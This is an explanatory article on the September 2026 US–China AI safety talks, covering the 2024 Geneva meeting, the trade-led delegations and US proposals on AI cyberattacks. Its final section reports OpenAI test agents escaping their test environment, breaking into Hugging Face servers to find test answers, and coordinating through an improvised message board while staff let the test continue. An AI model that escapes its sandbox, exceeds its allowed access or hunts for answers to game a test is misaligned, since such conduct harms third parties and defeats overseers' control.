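# The US–China AI safety talks of September 2026

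## Background: how the two governments came to agree on AI talks

The US–China AI safety talks of September 2026 were the first official AI talks between the two governments under President Donald Trump. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Within a week the two governments had agreed to hold recurring talks on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a Reuters report quoted by the news site Slashdot in *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

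The two teams discussed AI during a round of economic and trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that they had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". The meeting was the countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump, though China's commerce ministry called it simply their first, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Officials of the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their disappointment with that meeting shaped what people on both sides expected of a second attempt.

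### Terms, and the risks that rivals share

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little or no human direction. For example, it might search a computer network for weak points and then act on what it finds. Guardrails are limits that developers build into a model or its use to prevent harm, such as a refusal to help design a weapon. Diplomats also use the word for limits that governments agree on, and it is not always clear which sense an official means.

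Most leading US developers keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can run the model and alter it without the developer's knowledge. This makes it hard to preserve the safeguards the model had at release. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this an unsolved technical problem and note that almost all Chinese models are open-weight. Once a powerful model's weights are on the internet, a government has far fewer ways to keep it away from criminals.

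The case for talks between rivals starts from harms that neither government can keep out on its own. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, made this case in January 2026 in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He argued that terrorist organisations and other non-state actors could use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure or make new bioweapons, and that they could target either country. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere.

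AI can cause accidents even when no one is using it maliciously. Sullivan's examples include AI-powered trading that sets off a market crash and, further in the future, a powerful system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

An AI accident can also be mistaken for an attack, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned days before the May 2026 summit, in an essay that the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises. Suppose an AI agent run by a company in one country malfunctions and breaks into a power operator's network in the other. The operator's government sees an intrusion from a rival's territory and has perhaps hours to decide what it means. If it has no quick way to ask, or no reason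 to believe the answer, it may well treat the malfunction as deliberate. Military use of AI makes this worse because it gives commanders less time to decide. The argument for an incident channel rests largely on cases like this.

Sullivan, who favours talks, concedes that verification is harder than in nuclear arms control, because algorithms are harder to count than missiles and it is difficult to establish everything an algorithm can do. Many people in Washington also doubted that the US should talk at all. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the *Los Angeles Times* in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Mehta described their reasoning as being that the winner of the AI race takes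 everything, so the US must speed up. For someone who believes that, a shared risk is a poor reason to slow down or to share information with China.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first attempt grew out of a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The following April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold a first formal meeting. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that shortly before the meeting, US officials stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation. Those policies included export controls on advanced chips, which Chinese officials were eager to discuss.

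The delegations met on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. The Americans argued that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to benefit from them, and raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). They also wanted to keep lines of communication open.

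China's foreign ministry emphasized different issues. In its account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI and for a widely accepted global framework of standards. The delegation also took "a stern stance" on US restrictions and pressure in the field of AI. Both accounts described the conversation as constructive, but it produced no joint statement or joint project.

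Four people who attended gave the *Los Angeles Times* a less favorable account, saying the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer says the meeting failed because the US had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China had sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same explanation. They also say the meeting focused on military applications of AI, though neither government's published account mentions any.

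The named witnesses are all Americans, who would be unlikely to blame their own side. But the Chinese readout is compatible with their account, since its sharpest passage is the complaint about US restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* presents the AI talks as something Beijing valued mainly for steadying the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. On that view, the Chinese delegates were less obstructive than they seemed, because they had come to use the AI talks to discuss US–China relations. Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed further work.

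### The nuclear statement, November 2024

One result followed six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point about nuclear weapons.

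The agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control took more than a year to negotiate, even though few people, if any, want to give that control to a machine. Sullivan gives two reasons. Chinese officials were routinely sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not accept it without distancing itself somewhat from Moscow.

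The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On its wording, either country could still have AI sort early-warning data or help plan strikes. It is often described more broadly, as in the *Los Angeles Times*, which calls it an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua center, regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications as unrealistic, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The two leaders also did not create any means of verifying compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each country had its own reasons to keep people in charge, regardless of what the other did, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. They think this is a good model for later understandings, but it works only where both governments already want the same thing.

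### Why no second round followed

Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in August 2024 to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). They set no date, and Biden left office in January 2025.

Both sides let the matter drop. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that Xi and Wang were convinced a channel was needed and authorised the effort, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. He also thought that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue, but found that it had little interest and a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI.

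Sullivan is not a neutral witness to his successors' conduct, but Geopolitechs also describes Washington as lukewarm after Trump's return, and says the two governments' negotiations centred on chip exports and computing power. The new administration also had little reason to hurry, given what the earlier talks had achieved. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), rated their outcomes as modest and the nuclear statement as the most significant advance.

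In the meantime, unofficial contact continued through Track II talks, in which private experts meet without their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and national security for years, including through periods of high tension. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the dialogue survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust, since both governments saw that AI could raise the risk of unintended escalation.

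### Mythos and the state of the race

On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public. The same ability could help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them, so Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to let them strengthen their systems first. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

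In Washington, Mythos alarmed people who had shown little interest in AI safety. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that Bessent met the heads of the largest US banks about their exposure, then recommended within the administration that the government review future models before release. The recommendation caused a backlash in Silicon Valley, and the White House assured the industry that any review would be strictly voluntary.

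Chinese officials also changed their views. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says they first treated the model's reputation as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they began to worry that US firms would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. This motive is more self-interested than any offered in Geneva, and probably more durable. It also gives Beijing a reason to ask for access to the models, a request few people in Washington would consider.

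Trump said the US was ahead "by a lot", and Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* more usefully measures the lead in time, and says that Chinese developers tend to match the best American systems months later and that the gap has narrowed in recent years. Those developers include DeepSeek, whose R1 model outperformed several top US models using a fraction of the computing power, and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. A lack of money and chips holds them back. According to figures that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave the *Los Angeles Times*, leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth around $20 billion each in May 2026, compared with nearly $800 billion for OpenAI. Some heads of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. US officials also worried that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap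 through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

A lead of months is short for safety purposes. If the estimate is right, a Chinese company would have a model similar to the April version of Mythos within about a year, and might publish the weights. Singer expected comparable Chinese models "soon", with comparable risks.

The two countries also appeared to have different goals for AI. Most of the large US companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, while Chinese policy emphasizes spreading AI through factories and services. Sullivan believes this difference is real and thinks it explains why Chinese officials found talk of loss of control abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, does not believe that China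 is indifferent to AGI, and says it is behind because it lacks the means, not by choice. Chinese negotiators can say that preventing loss of control is America's problem if only American companies are pursuing AGI, but both governments have developers to restrain if Chinese laboratories would pursue it too given the chips. Singer sees a change in China since 2024: Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to those of Anthropic's own tests.

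### The Beijing summit, May 2026

On 6 May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks and might put them on the agenda of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing the following week. According to Reuters' summary, *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*, Bessent was leading for the US and China had not yet named a counterpart. The plan was for regular meetings. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the topics from the same report: unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. An AI hotline was also under discussion. On 10 May a senior US official told reporters that the administration wanted a channel for communicating about AI, in a form "yet to be determined".

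Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two presidents discussed AI but signed nothing on it, and Trump's remarks afterwards were mixed. When the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether the countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered "That could be", then said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", and finally that "we want to have some guardrails". On Air Force One, a reporter asked what kind. Trump replied, according to The Next Web, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time".

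Bessent was more definite in a CNBC interview that Geopolitechs transcribed. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would begin talking and "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He named the "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment, and said meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks".

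The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days after the summit, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, beef, poultry and rare earths. It presents two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the "cornerstone" of the agreement. It does not mention AI. The Board of Trade could not easily have taken up the subject either, since its remit is "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that seems to exclude AI, as Liu observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. The omission is odd if the AI talks were one of the trip's three great achievements, and it fits Trump's half-interest better than Bessent's enthusiasm.

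China formally confirmed the agreement on 19 May. Answering a question at a daily briefing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the remarks. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but gave no agenda, date or list of participants. He did not mention Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors. The two governments had agreed to talk, but had not yet given a shared public description of what the talks would cover.

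US senators were already divided, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the administration was right to seek some kind of international agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft.

A first meeting four to eight weeks after the end of the summit would have fallen between mid-June and mid-July. The US government spent part of that time in a dispute with Anthropic. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July officials had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users,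 MacCarthy and Schonander wrote. The talks had not begun by then, and later that month Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that they would take place in September.

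## How the talks were arranged, and why the Treasury led them

On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would probably take place in September, before Xi's visit to the US, planned for the 24th. Four of its five sources named Bessent as head of the US side. Three said that preparations were at an early stage and that the two governments had not settled the agenda, the location or the other participants.

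Neither government explicitly confirmed this. The White House, the State Department and the Treasury did not immediately respond to questions. When Fox Business asked Bessent about the talks the same day, he complained instead that Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones. On 22 July China's foreign ministry said that Beijing was willing to work with Washington to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI. One source told Reuters that Chinese officials would spend the next month deciding whom to send and from which ministries.

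### The September report and the denials

By 4 September, two people briefed on the planning had told Reuters that they expected the talks in the middle of the month (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). One said the US wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the alleged copying of American models. Both warned that the agenda and participants could still change.

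News agencies often update a story after sending it out, and other outlets may keep publishing an earlier version. Three versions of Chen's story are online, each with a different official response. In the version on the Indian site ThePrint, a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October" about AI. In the version on a radio station's website, a Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned. The White House declined to comment in both. In the third, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), which the Deccan Chronicle ran on 7 September, a White House official denied that any "AI-related" meeting was scheduled for the middle of the month. GDN Online also carried this denial.

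The third version is probably the latest, since the White House had decided to comment by then. It is unclear which of the Treasury's two answers came first. If "no meeting" came first, the Treasury was moving towards admitting that something was planned, and if it came second, the Treasury was retreating from that admission.

The talks opened on 19 September with Bessent in the lead, so the anonymous sources were much closer to the truth than the spokespeople. But the sources, or Reuters, were wrong about the format. Chen described the meeting as the first under Trump "devoted exclusively to AI", and it became part of a round of trade talks. This may explain some of the confusion, because officials thinking of a separate AI meeting, perhaps in October, could say that none was planned for September while preparing to raise AI at a trade meeting. The White House's phrase "AI-related" is harder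 to excuse this way, unless the decision to include AI came after 7 September. The administration also had a political reason to say little, because it was arguing that the US couldn't slow down, as the AI industry was asking, while in a race with China.

Bessent confirmed the talks on 16 September, three days before they began. In a statement to the news site Axios, he said the US was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems" (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). By bifurcation he presumably meant a split into American and Chinese AI systems that do not work together. He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Other sources told Axios that the meetings would last several hours and cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. They described the agenda as flexible and said lower-ranking officials might continue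 the talks on the Monday.

### The go-betweens

While spokespeople were denying that a meeting was planned, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the dialogue, according to one of Chen's sources. The source said Mundie had become an important go-between. Mundie co-chairs one of several Track II dialogues on AI between the two countries. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities.

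Brookings says its own Track II dialogue lets participants test ideas and explore new issues before governments have fully developed their positions. Mundie's reported role went further, since he was trying out one government's proposals on the other. This is useful because Chinese officials tend to be suspicious of American proposals. If the Chinese side dislikes an idea, it can say so to a private citizen without rejecting an official offer, and Washington can deny having made one.

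Mundie's background at Microsoft probably helped him in Beijing. Reuters had reported in August that few foreign technology companies, if any, had a deeper relationship with the Chinese government than Microsoft. He also came from an industry with a large stake in what the governments decided. The account of his role comes from a single anonymous source, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the outcome.

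A more public contact took place in Beijing on 25 August. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue, their third in a series that began in 2023. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) places this format between formal diplomacy and purely private exchanges.

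About 40 people took part, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Chinese participants included serving officials, while Xinhua describes the Americans as figures from strategic and business circles, such as the Asia Society's co-chair John L. Thornton. The Americans could therefore report back to Washington but could not make commitments on its behalf. AI was one subject, alongside trade, culture, healthcare and food security. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, gives the theme as "Constructive Strategic Stability", the phrase the two governments had adopted for their relationship in May.

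The meeting matters mainly as a signal. The day before, Wang Huning, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, had received the American delegates. China Daily (2026) reported that the US side agreed that the two countries should guard against risks such as those from AI. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who attended the dialogue, wrote on social media that the participants had discussed AI guardrails. The Chinese reports are official accounts of what Americans said, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wanted to publicise than of what the delegates emphasised. They suggest that senior Party figures were content to have AI risk on the public agenda a month before Xi's trip.

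A week later, officials directly responsible for technology met at a G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, said on 1 September that he had a "great" meeting there with China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun. Bessent said his exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting that week were "limited". Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* treats these encounters as the unofficial start of the talks.

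That may be generous, given how little either man said about them. At the same event both countries signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage new AI-specific laws and call for governments to apply existing rules first. Domino Theory sees some common ground in this. But two governments can agree not to regulate a technology and still disagree about its dangers, or about what each should tell the other when something goes wrong.

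One of Chen's sources thought that Kratsios and Yin might attend the September talks. The leaders who appeared in public in New York were Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng, all of whom came from the trade negotiations.

### Why Bessent

The simplest explanation is that Bessent already ran the negotiations with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks, notes that Trump had given him authority over the trade negotiations and that the AI dialogue grew out of them. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer "are the point guys on China". On this account, the administration chose who would lead the talks based more on the country involved than on the subject.

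Bessent also had a record on AI. He had warned the banks about Mythos in the spring and had argued for government review of new models. In June he was one of the few cabinet members standing beside Trump at a G7 press conference where the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards. Curi and Caputo also report that he helped repair relations between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Their sources said the private sector and the operators of critical infrastructure trust him.

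These relationships mattered because the American proposals relied on companies to do much of the work. In the May interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, Bessent called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "very good partners" and stressed that everything they had done for the government was voluntary. He said he did not want to "stifle innovation". A negotiator with this outlook can probably get the companies to cooperate but is unlikely to offer China binding limits on them.

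No other part of the US government had a clear claim to the job. One candidate the Asia Society considers is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which knows more about testing frontier models than any other agency. But CAISI is not a regulator, cannot stop a release, and has only voluntary agreements with AI companies. It was also politically weak. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

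The Office of the National Cyber Director was trying to become the lead agency on frontier models, but it mainly works on network defense, and the Asia Society judges that it has less influence than the Treasury, which is close to the president. The National Security Agency has the influence and expertise, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The State Department's arms-control bureau would suit talks about military escalation better than talks about testing and releasing commercial products. The White House had been without an AI "czar" since David Sacks stepped down in March.

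The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate a frontier model are generally not the people with the power to decide what happens to it. The Treasury is a clear example of authority without expertise. It has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want to take part.

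### He Lifeng and the alternatives

China took longer to choose who would lead its side. In early May its official in the contacts was Liao Min, a vice finance minister, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Decoder summarises. A finance official was a natural counterpart for the US Treasury, but Beijing had not formally appointed anyone. By July there was a rumour, passed on by MacCarthy and Schonander, that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and in effect Xi's chief of staff. In September one of Chen's sources said that He Lifeng could lead, as Bessent's counterpart under diplomatic protocol, but that Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang instead.

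Each of these men would have represented a different part of the Chinese state. He Lifeng is a vice premier responsible for finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the US. Ding, also a vice premier, coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors, and outranks He Lifeng because he sits on the Standing Committee. Cai helps to oversee the country's internet regulator, which must approve AI services before the public can use them, and has a role in national security. Ding and Cai both had more relevant portfolios than He Lifeng for talks about what advanced models can do and how to control them.

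Beijing kept AI with the trade negotiators by sending He. The Asia Society says his network still has influence inside the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which has a growing role in AI. However, the commission is formally part of Ding's portfolio, and it deals more with data centres and industrial policy than with model safety. China therefore had a problem similar to the American one, because its senior lead negotiator was not in charge of AI.

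The choice also fits poorly with what Reuters' source said in July, that China wanted real technical discussions rather than political talks. Beijing may have planned to leave the technical work to lower-ranking officials once the leaders had approved it. It may also have matched Bessent's rank as a matter of course, in which case the American choice largely determined the Chinese one.

### The 2024 and 2026 delegations

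In 2024 both governments assigned AI to diplomats and security officials, but in 2026 they moved it to their trade teams.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Scott Bessent, Treasury; Jamieson Greer, Trade Representative |
| Chinese leaders | Foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
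| Subjects | AI risk and safety | AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues |

Analysts disagree about what was wrong with the delegations at Geneva. Rush Doshi, who led the earlier negotiations according to The Decoder, blames Beijing for sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. His account fits those of Singer and of MacCarthy and Schonander, who say American experts faced Chinese diplomats. The Asia Society thinks both sides lacked expertise, because the Americans had also relied on generalists from the National Security Council and the diplomatic service.

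The White House list of delegations does not fully support either view. China's team included officials from its science and industry ministries, its planning agency and its internet regulator, and the American team included officials from the Commerce Department. Both teams therefore included agencies with technical knowledge, although the list does not show how much individual delegates knew. The teams seem to have been mismatched mostly in who led them and what they had come to discuss.

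If so, the higher rank of the 2026 delegations was an improvement. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier can agree in advance on the purpose of a meeting and change the subject if it stalls. Chhabra and Center had far less freedom to do either. But neither Bessent nor He had an AI agency of his own to draw on for technical knowledge.

### Advantages of the trade channel

The main attraction of the trade teams was that, after several rounds of trade consultations, they were a "relatively frequent and stable channel", as *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out in May. The AI talks did not need a new institution, because they could use meetings that would happen anyway.

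Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* reports that in July Bessent and Greer spoke to He by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit. Relations were poor. A source familiar with the call accused China of measures that harmed US companies and said it had "continued to escalate and cause chaos". In late August, according to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), China's commerce ministry objected to a possible additional US tariff of 7.5%, and Washington imposed new sanctions on Chinese entities linked to Iran. The September talks still went ahead. In *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, Mueller (2026) reports Bessent as saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". The two governments then agreed on another round in November, whereas the Geneva talks never had a second round.

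Still, this was a fairly easy test. Both governments wanted a successful state visit and had a deadline of 24 September, so almost any channel would have looked productive that month. The next round and a Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen were both due in November. A harder test would be whether the officials keep meeting on AI when no summit is near.

The other advantage is access to the two presidents. When the New York talks ended on 20 September, Bessent said that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, and that the proposal would go to the summit for consideration, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The two governments agreed on a channel within the week. In 2024, six months passed between the Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons. The comparison makes the trade teams look somewhat more effective than they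 were, because agreeing to set up a channel commits neither side to much until someone decides what must go through it. But it suggests that negotiators with direct access to Trump and Xi can get a simple proposal approved quickly.

### Costs of the trade channel

The Fudan scholars also saw a drawback in putting the trade teams in charge, which they expected would pull the AI dialogue towards trade issues, including export controls. Singer had warned against this, as had MacCarthy and Schonander. Singer opposed any "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would loosen its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. The fear is that negotiators who handle both subjects will be tempted to trade one for the other, and that critics in Washington will suspect them of doing so even if they do not.

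After the New York talks, Greer said that US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI consultations, Caixin reports. Keeping them off the formal agenda was a clear improvement on Geneva, where they had taken over much of the conversation. Greer had an interest in saying so, since any hint of a bargain over chips would have caused trouble in Congress, but nothing announced that weekend contradicts him.

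The separation was less complete in practice. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Bessent and Greer presented the results together in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, covering the AI proposal, the new Board of Trade and a possible list of goods for lower tariffs, from farm products to medical devices. The same few people were negotiating all of these issues. Trade diplomacy had also already affected US policy towards Chinese AI companies. Reuters had reported that the administration was holding off on blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The delay shows how easily a decision about technology and security can become part of managing the wider relationship, although it was not a trade of chips for safety.

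A tariff dispute could also lead one side to suspend the trade talks, and the AI talks could stop with them. This may be the more serious danger. Governments would most need a way to report AI incidents when relations are bad, which is when a channel that depends on trade negotiators is most likely to close. The disputes of July and August did not close it, but they were mild compared with a full trade war.

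Of the objections to the Treasury leading the talks, lack of expertise remains the least resolved. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts from the agencies that understand the models. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who wrote that political authority "only helps if both sides bring real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". The New York talks did not need much of this expertise, because negotiators can agree to warn each other about dangerous models without knowing how to test one. Running the channel requires more of it, because one side has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report and the other has to judge whether the warning is true.

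By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled these questions privately, but the result so far is close to the Asia Society's prediction that the leaders' endorsement without the necessary institutions would produce "a channel rather than a process". The Asia Society expected a fuller system to take at least one or two years to build.

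That is a long time for an arrangement that depends so heavily on Bessent. He led the talks because Trump trusted him with China and AI companies were willing to work with him, and a successor at the Treasury would not necessarily have either advantage. Both the State Department post that Center held in 2024 and the channel he helped open ended with the change of administration.

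## What the US proposed: joint watch for AI cyberattacks and self-policing by AI companies

Chen's report of 4 September is the best guide to what the US wanted from the talks. Two sources told Chen when the talks would take place, but only one, who stayed anonymous, described the American proposals. According to that source, the US wanted the two governments to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks together. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. The source added that the US was worried about a future Chinese model with hacking abilities like Mythos's, and wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models.

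*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a second report, from Nikkei Asia, that put AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of the American list for the summit. Nikkei attributed this to people familiar with the preparations for Xi's visit. The US interest in cyberattacks is therefore fairly well supported, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. The self-policing idea comes only from Chen's source. It is also unclear what counts as an AI-directed attack, which could be anything from a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious code to a group of agents choosing their own targets.

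Bessent was vaguer in his on-the-record statement to Curi and Caputo on 16 September. He spoke of shared risks and of avoiding a split between the two countries' systems, but did not mention cyberattacks or self-policing. Both proposals would fit under shared risks, and a joint watch would presumably be harder to run if American and Chinese AI systems no longer worked together.

His remark that the talks would cover both open-weight and closed models has more practical consequences. A company that has published its model's weights can no longer monitor users or cut them off, so it has to do nearly all its policing before release. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed, so the same request would affect the two countries' companies quite differently.

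### The Hugging Face breach

Stan says AI safety was on the summit agenda because of a series of incidents with rogue agents over the summer. The most serious was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and, according to OpenAI, identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find the test answers.

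Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by a Modal Labs customer and an account on an unnamed service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

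OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

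Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had reported the matter to law enforcement and knew that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but did not know whose. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Reuters first reported the planned US–China talks the same day.

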